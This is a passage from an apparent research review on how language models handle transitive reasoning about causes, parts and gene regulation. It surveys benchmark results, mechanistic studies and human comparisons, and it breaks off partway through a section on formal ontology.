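A neuron diagram, which David Lewis made popular, consists of circles joined by lines. Each circle is a neuron that either fires or doesn't, and time runs from left to right. An arrow means that one neuron makes the next fire, and a line ending in a dot means that it stops the next from firing. In one much-discussed diagram, C makes D fire and D makes E fire. A would make B fire, and B would make E fire, but C stops B from firing. C corresponds to the trainee assassin and A to the supervisor, so C seems to be the cause of E's firing, even though E would have fired without C.

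In the text version, the first arrow becomes "If C would occur at t1, D would occur at t2", and the blocking line becomes an "unless" clause. Vervoort and Nikolaev stated which neurons fire at the start, then asked whether the last event occurs and what causes it to occur or not.

In 2023, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 found the right causes for one of the 25 diagrams. With GPT-4 it found them for 13 and was partly right about two more. In February 2025, three newer models answered a slightly different version:

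| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

The newer prompts asked only for the earliest causes and told the models to leave out their reasoning. Vervoort and Nikolaev suggest this may be why o3-mini did worse than the older GPT-4.

These scores combine errors about what happens with errors about what caused it. GPT-4 correctly worked out whether the last neuron fires in 23 of the 25 diagrams, so most of its mistakes were about causes. o3-mini was wrong about whether the neuron fires in at least nine diagrams. A model that gets this wrong has misread the rules or lost track of them, so its list of causes is weak evidence of how it chains causal links. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, named a cause that is not in the answer key in at least ten of its 15 partly correct answers.

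### A threat that cancels itself

The fifth diagram is the one that Vervoort and Nikolaev discuss as a failure of transitivity. C makes both B and D fire. B would make F fire, and F would block E, but D stops B from setting off F. Meanwhile, A starts a separate chain that makes E fire. Leaving out the neurons between A and E, the equations are:

A = 1; C = 1; B = C; D = C; F = B and not D; E = A and not F.

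Setting D to 0 while C stays at 1 gives F = 1 and E = 0, so E depends on D. D in turn depends on C. But setting C to 0 silences both B and D, so F stays at 0 and E is still 1. C starts a threat to E and also cancels it, just as the boulder both endangered the hiker and made him duck. Anyone who chains the links concludes that C caused E to fire, whereas the answer key lists only A among the earliest causes. (Philosophers call this double prevention, because D prevents something that would have prevented E.)

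GPT-4 correctly worked out the events up to F, which it said did not fire. It then concluded that E did not fire because F had not, although F would have blocked E only by firing. o3-mini also said that E did not fire. Neither model got far enough to make the mistake about transitivity. DeepSeek-R1 correctly said that E fired, but named both A and C as causes. Gemini named only A, but it named both A and C when Vervoort and Nikolaev used the same diagram in a later test.

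In another diagram, B starts the threat and C cancels it. E would not have fired without C, so C is a cause. DeepSeek-R1 correctly named A and C, the same answer it gave when C cancelled a threat that C itself had started. Gemini distinguished the two cases in the first test but not in the second.

DeepSeek-R1 named C in the fifth diagram, as one would expect if it treats causation as transitive. But it also listed causes that no chain supports. In one diagram, it listed F among the causes of G staying silent, although F can affect G only by making it fire and something else blocks G. Some of its extra causes may therefore come from a tendency to mention whatever happened at the start. It did not always do this, since in the assassin diagram it named C and left out A, the idle backup.

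Follow-up questions could separate these explanations. Vervoort and Nikolaev asked Gemini what would happen if an outside intervention stopped D, and it correctly replied that E would not fire. They did not ask what would happen without C, the question that matters for transitivity. In a larger diagram, Gemini correctly named C as a cause but wrongly claimed that removing D, the neuron through which C has its effect, would change nothing, so a model can list causes correctly and still be wrong about how they work.

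All this is slim evidence. The transitivity result rests on one diagram and a handful of answers, and the answer key is partly the researchers' own judgement, which they used wherever a standard reference book by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall gave no verdict to follow. They then tried definitions of "cause" until one agreed with all 25 verdicts. Under that definition, C is not a cause in the fifth diagram. DeepSeek-R1's answer would be correct under Lewis's definition, which counts C as a cause because a chain of dependences leads from C to E.

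The models did much worse when diagrams had interrupted or crossing paths. The wording of the questions seems to matter less. Replacing the letters with invented names such as "Aness" made no difference, and describing the links with the word "causes" changed only a few answers from Gemini and o3-mini.

### Tests with idle backups

Other recent tests of what caused a particular event have less to do with transitivity. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) uses the case of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a warehouse fire that a night worker puts out before any smoke reaches the sprinklers. The question is whether the sprinklers prevented damage, and the correct answer is no.

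In both examples, the model has to distinguish the actual cause from a backup that had no effect. The backup's causal chain is interrupted, since Billy's rock never hits the bottle and the sprinklers never switch on. A model could get every such case right and still infer that the first event caused the last in a chain like the boulder's, where each event does cause the next.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, includes stories about causes and 58 questions about necessary and sufficient causes. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 45% of the causal-judgement questions correctly. People more readily call something a cause if it is unusual or breaks a rule, and the model sometimes missed this. Because such errors are unrelated to the structure of the events, the 45% doesn't measure how well the model handles causal chains.

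### Too little salt water and the wrong kind of dispute

Everyday causal chains often fail to be transitive for simpler reasons than the boulder example. *ReCo* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes two. In a threshold effect, the first cause produces too little of the intermediate effect to bring about the final one. For example, swimming in the sea causes people to swallow salt water, and swallowing salt water causes dehydration. But a swimmer swallows only tens of millilitres, which is too little to cause dehydration because that takes hundreds.

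In scene drift, the two links hold in different circumstances. Playing basketball can lead to a dispute, and a dispute can lead to a red card, but referees give red cards in football, not basketball. The word "dispute" refers to a different kind of event in each link. The chain about axons, cells and oak trees failed in the same way.

Both faults are in the middle event, so describing it more exactly exposes them. "Swallowing 30 millilitres of salt water" and "swallowing 500 millilitres of salt water" no longer look like the same event. Rewording does not help with the boulder example, because the same act of ducking appears in both links.

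To find out whether software could detect these breaks, Xiong and colleagues collected 2,911 Chinese and 1,400 English chains of five events each. Annotators marked the first link where a chain broke and which of the two faults caused the break. If a chain broke at its third link, for example, its first three events counted as a reliable chain and its first four as a broken one. The researchers then trained several models to tell reliable chains from broken ones, including BERT, an early language model from 2018, and their own BERT-based system, ReCo.

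They reported precision, recall and accuracy, from which one can work out the two error rates:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (324 reliable, 169 broken) | BERT | 69% | 15% | 61% |
| English | ReCo | 72% | 12% | 59% |
| Chinese (603 reliable, 399 broken) | BERT | 64% | 13% | 71% |
| Chinese | ReCo | 66% | 12% | 67% |

Even after training on thousands of labelled examples, the models accepted well over half of the broken chains. Because most of the test chains were reliable, a program that always answered "reliable" would have scored 66% in English and 60% in Chinese, not far below the models. These are the clearest figures for over-inference with causal chains, but they come from models far weaker than today's. If most of the training chains were also reliable, training would have encouraged the models to answer "reliable". Most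 of the English events were single words, so it is easy to imagine a setting where the chain would hold.

### Broken chains as wrong answers

The same group later built threshold effects and scene drift into *Com²* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a test for larger models. For each starting event, they had GPT-4o-mini write a sound chain of five events, a chain broken by scene drift and a chain broken by a threshold effect. In the 500 "Transition" questions, the model gets only the first event and has to choose the most plausible long-term outcome. The correct option is the end of the sound chain, and one of the wrong options is the end of a broken chain. The "Direct" questions are similar but have no option taken from a broken chain.

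| Model | Direct | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 75% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68% | 36% |

None of the 16 models scored above 50% on the Transition questions, and each scored 28 to 41 percentage points lower than on the Direct ones. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others. Two small models trained on more than 8,000 new questions improved much less on Transition than on the other tasks, although only 475 of the new questions were Transition questions.

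The drop is consistent with models following broken chains to their end, but the study reports only accuracy, not how often a model chose the end of the broken chain over another wrong option. The models also never see the chains, so a wrong choice may not come from joining two links. Some questions may not test chaining at all. The study's example of a Transition question asks for the first step in building a bookshelf, and the correct answer is to gather materials and tools.

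Scores were even lower, between 24% and 34%, on questions in which an additional event interrupts a chain. The right answer was supposed to be the end of a second, less likely chain, and the end of the interrupted chain was supposed to be a wrong option. However, GPT-4o-mini's instructions for generating these chains required both to end in the same event. If it followed them, the right answer and that wrong option would have been identical. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that models ignore interruptions.

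One way to avoid scene drift is to keep all the events in a single context. In *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts*, Koupaee, Bai and colleagues (2025) warn that joining separate causal pairs can produce contradictions in threshold and scene. They gave GPT-4o the events from one news story at a time and had several copies of it debate which events caused which. Each copy focused on one aspect, such as the order of events or whether one was a precondition of another. Accuracy, averaged over causal and non-causal pairs, was 71% when the model listed all the links at once and 79% after the debate. They did not measure how many of the remaining errors came from faulty chaining.

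### Climate chains, checked link by link

Models also write causal chains. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) took 276 cause-effect pairs from discussions of climate change on Reddit and X. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to fill in the steps between each cause and its effect. The models produced more than 16,000 chains, most with four or five links.

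The researchers then gave the links back to the models one at a time and asked, "Does X cause Y?" The models accepted most of them, but they also accepted about half of the links when the researchers reversed cause and effect. Some reversals are reasonable. For example, warming melts ice, and melting ice causes warming. But rewording the question as "Is Y caused by X?" changed the models' answers far more often for reversed links than for the original ones.

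A chain counted as intact only if the model judging it accepted every link and rejected every reversal. If that model accepted half of all reversals at random, a chain of four links would pass only about one time in 16, even if the model accepted every forward link. Reasoning models generally wrote more intact chains than other models, though GPT-4o also did well.

Longer chains have more links that can fail, so Allein and colleagues also looked at how the share of good links in a chain varied with its length. They expected longer chains to have a smaller share, which was true for some models, but for others the share was larger.

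Ten students then judged 36 of o1's chains, four students to each chain. By majority vote, 27 chains were intact and 24 were coherent. The 27 out of 36 may not reflect o1's usual success rate, because for each of 18 pairs the researchers had picked one chain that the models tended to accept and one that they tended to reject. The students and the models disagreed about half of the chains, and the students agreed with each other little more than chance would predict.

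None of these checks tests whether the chain as a whole holds when its links do. Allein and colleagues acknowledge this with an example: cold narrows blood vessels, narrowed vessels raise blood pressure, high blood pressure causes strokes, and strokes cause death. Every link can be true, but the rise in pressure from a cold day is usually too small to cause a stroke. The students' coherence test might not catch this, because it asked whether each step followed from the one before. A model that accepts all four links might also claim that cold weather kills people through strokes, but no one has measured how often models make that kind of claim.

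### Genes that regulate genes

Several recent tests involve biological pathways, but none of those described here measures how often a model wrongly concludes that a regulator of a regulator is itself a regulator. In most of them, the chain is assumed to hold. In the biological networks of *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, for example, no other path can reverse the result of the two stated links. The experiments suggest that models mostly store the two links separately and combine them only when a question requires it.

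*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) also tests whether models can follow chains that do reach an outcome, using 1,449 questions that trace a mutation through a pathway of activation and inhibition to a disease. *BioMaze* (2025) includes questions about whether x can activate, inhibit or relieve y. These could reveal when a model wrongly says yes, but the benchmark does not sort them by whether the answer requires chaining two regulatory links.

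Some software that supplies models with biological knowledge also uses the rule for multiplying signs. In *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025), a program applies the rule to paths of any length. If one positive and one negative path connect two genes, as in an incoherent feed-forward loop, the program records both results, which describes the paths accurately but doesn't determine the overall effect.

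*PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most promising data for a test of over-inference. The researchers ask models whether one gene's activity goes up, goes down or stays unchanged when a drug or a genetic change acts on another part of the cell. The correct answers come from laboratory measurements. The models must also name the regulatory links involved, which the researchers compare with paths taken from databases.

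For genes whose activity rose or fell, Kim and colleagues kept only the paths whose multiplied signs matched the measured direction, so a path on which the sign rule fails never becomes a reference answer. For unchanged genes, they looked for paths on which the state of the cell masks the signal, as when a signal inhibits a gene that is already silent. Such a path resembles a threshold effect because it exists in the database but makes no difference to the last gene.

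Unchanged genes account for about a third of the test questions that have reference paths (9,737 of 29,477). A model's false-alarm rate would be the share of these questions for which it predicts a rise or fall. The main score doesn't show this rate separately, because it averages accuracy over all three answers. "Unchanged" means only that the experiment detected no clear change, so a few apparent false alarms might be correct predictions. Kim and colleagues report that existing models sometimes reached the right answer through faulty logic or through links that pointed in the wrong direction.

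In *Large Language Models for Zero-shot Inference of Causal Structures in Biology* (2025), researchers asked a model, for many pairs of genes, whether one gene has a causal effect on the other. The researchers then added every link that transitivity would imply. If the model had said that A affects B and B affects C, they added a link from A to C. This generally made the results agree less well with the known effects. In some cases, the results with the added links were better when the original prompt had included descriptions of the genes or findings from the literature than when it had not.

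The decline could come from errors in the model's proposed links, even if gene regulation is transitive. If 70% of those links are correct and the errors are independent, both links in a chain of two will be correct only 49% of the time. Many of the added links would then be inferred from at least one false link. The experiment is a good reason not to extend a model's guesses automatically, but it doesn't show whether the model would have inferred the added links itself.

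## Why would a model infer too much in one case and too little in another?

Most research on multi-hop questions has found that models infer too little, failing to combine facts they have learned. This is compatible with models also inferring too much, because a model that cannot work out an answer usually gives one anyway, and that answer may fit a rule that does not hold. How a model learned its facts affects both errors.

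### Two facts that a model cannot join

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an invented world. The world had 2,000 entities, each linked to others by 20 relations, for a total of 40,000 facts. The training data included every fact on its own and 273,600 two-hop examples. Each example gave a starting entity, two relations and the final entity, in the same form as "the mother of the author of *Frankenstein* is Mary Wollstonecraft".

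The researchers kept 2,000 of the facts out of the two-hop examples, so the model never practised using them in a chain. They then tested new chains:

| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| practised in chains | practised in chains | perfect after long training |
| seen only on its own | practised in chains | reliable, but later in training |
| practised in chains | seen only on its own | near chance |
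| seen only on its own | seen only on its own | near chance |

The failures depend entirely on the second fact. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to where in the network each step happens. The network's eight layers process the question in order. By the fifth, the model has identified the middle entity (Mary Shelley in the example), and the later layers use it to take the second step. But when the model learns a fact in isolation, the early layers find the answer and the later layers only pass it on, so the later layers never learn to use that fact for a second step.

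To test this explanation, the researchers made the last four layers share their parameters with the first four, so that whatever the early layers learned was also available for the second step. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was unpractised and to 84% when both were. With real facts in ordinary sentences, accuracy was 79% and 66%. Correcting the suspected fault improved accuracy, which is good evidence for the explanation in small networks.

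These models had to answer immediately, from facts stored in their parameters. The large models in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* were much better at joining two links, but their prompts stated both links. A model that writes down the middle entity should also avoid the problem.

### Parents, children and grandparents

The wording of the training text can matter as much as the facts in it. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) fine-tuned four existing language models (trained them further) on facts about roughly 512 renamed people from Wikidata, a public database. They left out some facts that the others implied and later asked the models for the missing facts.

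One version of the text named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left that person out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also included single facts.

| Inference | Middle person named | Middle person left out |
|---|---|---|
| from a successor to a predecessor, or the reverse | about 1% correct | 45% correct |
| from two parent links to a grandparent | about 1% correct | 73% correct |
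| from a parent to a child, or the reverse | failed | failed |

If the text names Ines, a model can predict "Vera" from that name alone. Otherwise, it has to identify Dana's parent and represent that person in a form it can use for the next step.

The 73% partly reflects an easier task. The models never saw "Dana's grandparent is Vera", but they did see "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", so they only had to learn that the two phrases mean the same thing. In a small transformer trained from scratch, removing such sentences lowered accuracy from 92% to 50%. Model size does not explain the failure on the other wording, which names the middle person. Models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on longer articles, found under 1% of the missing grandparents with that wording, compared with 73% to 90% when the articles left out the middle person.

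The failure with parents and children is odd because the inference is so simple. If Bram is Dana's parent, then Dana is Bram's child, however many children Bram has. Detkov and Thomson traced the failure to siblings. In invented family trees where every parent had one child, a small transformer got 99% of the missing links right. When each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, it got 63%, and when the chance was 75% or more, it got at most 3%. The model seems to learn a stronger rule than it needs, that going from a person to a parent and then to that parent's child leads back to the same person. Siblings are exceptions to that rule, and as they become more common, the model stops making the valid inference too.

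Some of the wrong answers looked like over-inference. In further experiments, small networks learned how actions such as "left" and "right" lead from one place to another in worlds of 1,024 places. In one of these worlds, "right" always undoes "left", but a network that had not learned this rule often answered as if both actions led to the same place. Across four kinds of world and four kinds of network, 64% of the errors had this form when the training text named the middle places. The training data contradicted the false rule at almost every place. The networks may have over-applied the false rule, or they may have fallen back on the place they most strongly associated with the starting point. A wrong "yes" on a test of parts or causes therefore does not by itself show that a model treats the relation as transitive.

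### Does training create a ranking?

In other experiments, training alone led a network to treat a relation as transitive. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave seven images a hidden order from A (highest) to G (lowest). They trained a two-layer transformer to pick the higher of two neighbours in the order, then tested it on pairs that were not neighbours, such as B and E.

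The training data do not determine the answer for these pairs. For example, if the relation were "beat at chess", Ana may have lost to Cleo even though Ana beat Bea and Bea beat Cleo. Geerts and colleagues point out that a model that extends the order shows a bias, since another model could fit the same training data without extending it.

The result depended on how the model learned the order. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the model stored it in its parameters and extended it to the other pairs. It did better on pairs further apart, as people and monkeys do. When the order changed with every prompt, and each prompt listed the neighbouring pairs, the model learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. It did not extend the order, apart from some success on pairs that included A or G, each of which is always on the same side of a comparison. It could learn to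 extend the order from a prompt only if its training questions included pairs that were not neighbours.

A little algebra explains the first result. Suppose the model gives each item x a score s(x) and says that x is higher than y when s(x) − s(y) is positive. Then:

s(A) − s(C) = [s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)].

Training on neighbours makes both brackets positive, so the left side is positive too. If the scores of A, B and C are 7, 6 and 5, neighbours differ by 1 but A and C differ by 2, so the more distant pair is easier to tell apart. Scores of this kind cannot represent three chess players who each beat the next in a circle. In line with this explanation, the prompt-reading model did extend the order after Geerts and colleagues first trained it on linear regression, a task that encourages it to place items on a line.

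They also looked for a similar effect in seven existing language models. The questions asked which things are larger, and some of the stated sizes contradicted common knowledge, such as a goldfish being larger than a dolphin. All but the smallest model did better when told to imagine the items on a number line than on a circle. The gap was widest when the models could not rely on prior knowledge. However, both prompts said that the items ran "from smallest to largest", which makes little sense on a circle, so the models may have done worse with the circle simply because that prompt was confusing.

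"Larger than" is transitive, so every extra inference in that test was correct. Repeating the number-line prompt with "beat at chess", which is not transitive, would show whether a ranking also causes over-inference. The experiments with small transformers show that training can produce a transitive bias, but the idea that this bias explains why large models overextend "part of" or "causes" is a conjecture.

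The conjecture also has limits. A score cannot represent "friend of" or "next to", because s(x) − s(y) and s(y) − s(x) cannot both be positive. A ranking would not be enough for parthood either, because a model that ranked things by size alone would count every small thing as part of every larger one. A ranking by time seems more plausible for causes. A model might be given that A causes B and B causes C, correctly place A before C, and then infer from that order that A causes C.

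### Matching words without following the chain

A model can also reach an answer without using the relation. For example, if a question asks what climate "is generally described in terms of", and the fact given with it repeats those words and ends with "temperature and moisture", the model can answer just by matching the words.

Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, studied such shortcuts in LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5, two families of models from 2022 and 2023. They gave the models multiple-choice science questions, each with two facts that must be combined to find the answer, and removed words from those facts. If a model combines the facts, removing the words they share should greatly reduce its performance, because those words connect one fact to the other.

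| Facts in the prompt | LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA 2, 13 billion | Flan-T5, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| both facts, complete | 74% | 90% | 97% |
| words shared by the facts removed | 47% | 88% | 90% |
| answer words removed | 40% | 75% | 83% |
| no facts | 43% | 55% | 79% |

The larger LLaMA model lost only 2 percentage points without the link, but 15 when the answer was missing from the facts. Shuffling the words within each fact also made little difference. The models were not reconstructing the sentences, since they could restore the original order only 10% to 21% of the time when asked.

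On a second set of questions, which weren't multiple choice, the models seemed to look for the right type of answer, such as a date for a "when" question. Mehrafarin and colleagues scored these answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones. The larger LLaMA model scored 74 with the original facts, 63 with their words shuffled, 49 with gibberish in place of the names, dates and numbers, and 10 with both changes. Flan-T5 scored 97 with gibberish alone, perhaps because its training had included similar reasoning questions. With both changes, it scored 59.

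A model that picks the only date in the prompt would also give that date if the two facts were about different people. That would be over-inference, but the study does not measure it, because its answer key still counts the original answer as correct after the link between the facts is removed. The study does show that a model can answer correctly without linking the facts. The models tested are also old, and o1's ability to follow swapped definitions in QSTRBench suggests that later models rely less on surface wording, at least when the prompt defines its terms. Similarity between nouns is another surface cue, and it influenced how models extended properties from birds to robins.

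### Good guesses and false associations

A model might also overextend a relation by the same process that lets it generalize correctly. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalization or Hallucination?* using pairs of facts about people with invented names. For example, someone who lives in Paris probably speaks French, but living there doesn't suggest that they program in Java.

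The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each test, they divided the invented people among five groups, such as residents of five cities, and gave each group a second fact, such as a language. The models learned the first fact for everyone but the second for only 20% of people, as few as four in each group. The researchers tested whether the models would supply the second fact for the rest.

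The models ranked ten possible answers by probability. The figures below are the average position of the answer that fitted the pattern, where 0 is the top and random ordering would give 4.5:

| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
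| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The models did best when the pattern agreed with their earlier training, but most also learned the arbitrary patterns. Qwen 2 did not learn two of these patterns, including the one that contradicted the real languages.

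Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary cases hallucination, which is a little harsh. If you know which programming language some people from a country use, and they all use Java, then Java is a sensible guess for the next person from there. The guess becomes over-inference when the model states it as fact, or offers it when asked what follows from the premises.

Their mathematical analysis of a one-layer transformer shows that training favours a small nuclear norm, which measures the size of a grid of numbers and tends to be low when the rows share a pattern. In a simplified example of this effect, invented here, each person has a row with two entries, the first for living in Paris and the second for speaking French. Two people have the row (1, 1). A third has (1, x), where x is unknown because the training data do not include that person's language.

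| Value of x | Nuclear norm | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.58 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 2.45 | 6 |

The nuclear norm is smallest when x is 1, so training that keeps it low fills the gap with "speaks French". The sum of squares is smallest when x is 0, so training that keeps it low leaves the gap empty. Huang and colleagues found the same contrast in practice, where a one-layer model with two separate matrices for this step filled the gaps and a version that merged them into one did not. The calculation is the same if the second column stands for "codes in Java".

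The mechanism is well established for the one-layer model. The five larger models behave as it predicts, but the experiments don't show that the same mathematics is responsible. Applying the idea to chains is a further step. A model that often reads that A is part of B, B is part of C and A is part of C might learn to supply the third statement whenever it has the first two, even when the third is false, as with the musician's arm and the orchestra. If so, a model fine-tuned on a new relation should over-infer more as the share of training chains that hold goes up. Researchers could test this by varying that share while keeping the amount of text the same.

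How a model represents a fact also affects whether it can draw further inferences from that fact. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) assigned arbitrary animals to the answers to familiar questions, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They taught models the animals for some places, such as Paris, without explaining the rule, then asked for the animals for other places, such as Munich.

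Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a linear probe, a simple classifier based on weighted sums, could predict each place's continent from the model's activations. Across 70 relations, the better the probe did, the better the model later generalized, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the eleven models tested. The model's recall of the original facts predicted generalization less well (0.63 to 0.74). A model may therefore be able to state a fact without representing it in a form that supports new learning, which would be one source of under-inference.

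The probe also predicted some of the mistakes. If a model matched Munich with the zebra, it had in effect put Munich in Asia. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of such errors, against 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among places. So a false conclusion can come from the same structure in the activations that supports correct ones, though most errors had some other source. The study is correlational, since Mehri and Schütze did not change how a model represents a relation and measure the effect.

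Proietti and Lenci found separate directions in word vectors for the parts of vehicles, birds and buildings. If those directions guide learning in the same way, a model that learns a rule from car parts might apply it to other vehicles, even where it fails, but rarely to birds. This is a guess, but the method with invented labels could test it.

### Could models have learned the habit from people?

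People overextend relations too, and models learn from what people write. Johnson-Laird's example was "blood relative", which many participants treated as transitive until a reminder about marriage made them think of a counterexample. Psychologists call such relations pseudo-transitive. Kuczaj and Donaldson described a similar error in children in a 1982 paper whose title asks whether a boy who loves a girl also loves the dog she loves.

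People readily add causal links that do not exist. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* (2020) reports an experiment in which 30 participants had to work out which variables influenced which. Adding a nonexistent link accounted for 82% of their errors, compared with 59% expected by chance. When X affected Z only through Y, they correctly left out a direct link from X to Z 16% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Their error in these cases was inferring that X affected Z directly. Saying only that X causes Z would have been correct, because X did affect Z through Y.

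People chain verbal statements just as easily. In an example from *Causal reasoning with forces* (2015), people who hear that sanding causes dust and that dust causes sneezing conclude that sanding causes sneezing. If the second statement is instead that dust prevents adhesion, they conclude that sanding prevents adhesion, which follows the sign rule from gene regulation.

But people also refuse to chain causes when the links are strong. In *Causal networks or causal islands?* (2015), Johnson and Ahn asked whether people store causal knowledge as one connected network or as separate "islands", each with its own mechanism. On the second view, a person could accept that A causes B and B causes C without accepting that A causes C. The results favoured islands. People chained exercise, thirst and drinking water, which they think of as one familiar sequence. They were much less willing to say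 that sex causes nausea, though they agreed that sex causes pregnancy and pregnancy causes nausea. If the nausea would not have occurred without the pregnancy, nor the pregnancy without the sex, most philosophical theories of causation would count the sex as a cause, so by that standard these participants inferred too little.

A model that learned its habits from people should therefore make both errors on the same items as people do. It should chain "blood relative" more often than "loves", improve after a reminder about marriage, and accept the chain about exercise more readily than the one about pregnancy. Researchers could test this by giving people and models the same questions and comparing their answers item by item.

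Even a close match would not prove that models inherited the pattern from people, because two learners can develop the same bias independently. The small transformer that Geerts and colleagues trained had seen only images and labels, never human text, and it still did better on distant pairs, as people do. For stronger evidence, one could train two models on the same material about an invented relation, add people's mistaken conclusions about it to one model's training text, and then test both on new chains. If only that model overextended the relation, this would prove that human mistakes in text can cause the error. To find out whether such mistakes matter in practice, one could also count them in Dolma, a large open collection of training text that Mehri and Schütze searched for the names in their own study. None of the studies described here has done either, so inheritance from people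 remains a conjecture.

### How doubt builds up along a chain

Even a sound way of joining links gives unreliable results if the links are uncertain. If five links are each 90% reliable and their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

| Number of links | All hold, if each is 90% reliable | All hold, if each is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
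| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

The 59% figure assumes that errors in the five links are independent. If the errors always occur together, for instance because all five links come from one bad source, the chance that all five hold is 90%. If no two errors ever occur together, it is 50%. The conclusion can also be true when a link is false, since A may cause E by some other route, so 59% is the chance that every link holds, not the chance that the conclusion is true. The chain therefore doesn't justify a model output that presents the conclusion as certain.

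In *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections*, Khashabi, Sadeqi Azer and colleagues (2019) studied a related problem mathematically. They imagine a network of clear concepts and a noisy network of words. A reasoning system sees only the network of words, where one concept may have several words, one word may stand for several concepts, and some links are missing or false. To decide whether a chip is a nutrient, for example, the system has to find a path from "chip" to "nutrient" that doesn't pass through computer parts.

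They prove that a system can reliably tell whether two concepts are connected if the noise is low and the path has only a few steps. With somewhat more noise, no system can do so once the distance grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of concepts. That distance can be short, because if each concept has ten neighbours, six steps can reach up to a million others. Almost everything is then within reach of everything else, and a few false links can create a path between unrelated words. The proof is about whether a path exists and does not depend on how any particular model works.

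In trained networks, accuracy over several rounds of inference can fall faster than multiplying the accuracy of each step would predict. Detkov and Thomson grouped missing facts by how many rounds of inference it takes to derive them. A small transformer recovered 95% of the facts that needed one round, 49% of those that needed two, 15% for three and 5% for four. Each inference in that world uses three earlier facts. If all three came from the first round and each step worked 95% of the time, accuracy at the second round should be about 81%, not 49%. Training on longer sequences raised second-round accuracy to around 90%, so the steep fall was partly a result of the training.

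An argument that chains together claims about parts, causes or regulation can fail even if every link is true, because the relation may not carry over from one link to the next. Five links have four joins between them. If each link and each join independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that the whole argument holds is 39%, compared with 59% if only the links could fail.

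## How much of the error does formal ontology explain, and can it correct it?

A teacher can prove that 1/2 + 1/3 is not 2/5, but the proof does not explain how a pupil got 2/5. The pupil may have added the numerators and denominators separately, or may have guessed. If the same pupil then writes that 1/3 + 1/4 is 2/7, the first explanation becomes much more likely, because adding them separately gives exactly that answer.

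Formal ontology can show why a model's answer is wrong, but not why the model gave it. When a model answers that a musician's arm is part of the orchestra, one possible explanation is that it confused two senses of "part". Supporting that explanation requires a pattern of answers that this confusion predicts and that guessing would not produce.

### Five faults and the answers they predict

| Fault | Premises | Tempting conclusion |
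|---|---|---|
| The relation changes its sense | The ring is in the safe, and the safe is in the catalogue | The ring is in the catalogue |
| "Every" or "some" gets lost | Every piston is part of an engine, and some engines are part of a lawnmower | Every piston is part of a lawnmower |
| The relations change places | Sam is the boss of Ben, and Ben is the husband of Cara | Sam is the husband of Cara's boss |
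| An opposing path goes unnoticed | Widening a road attracts more cars, and more cars slow the traffic | Widening a road slows the traffic |
| A missing rule counts as permission | The museum trusts the courier, and the courier trusts the locksmith | The museum trusts the locksmith |

More exact wording can reveal that a word changes sense between premises. Given "the ring is in the safe" and "the safe is in the catalogue", a model that simply chains the word "in" should conclude that the ring is in the catalogue. It should stop doing so when the premises say "inside the safe" and "listed in the catalogue". If it accepts the conclusion with both wordings, the ambiguity of "in" does not explain the error.

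One can test the piston example with all four combinations of "every" and "some" in the two premises. The conclusion follows only when both premises use "every", but a model that ignores these words will give the same answer all four times. Kirkpatrick and Sterken similarly found that adding "all" to generics hardly changed the models' answers.

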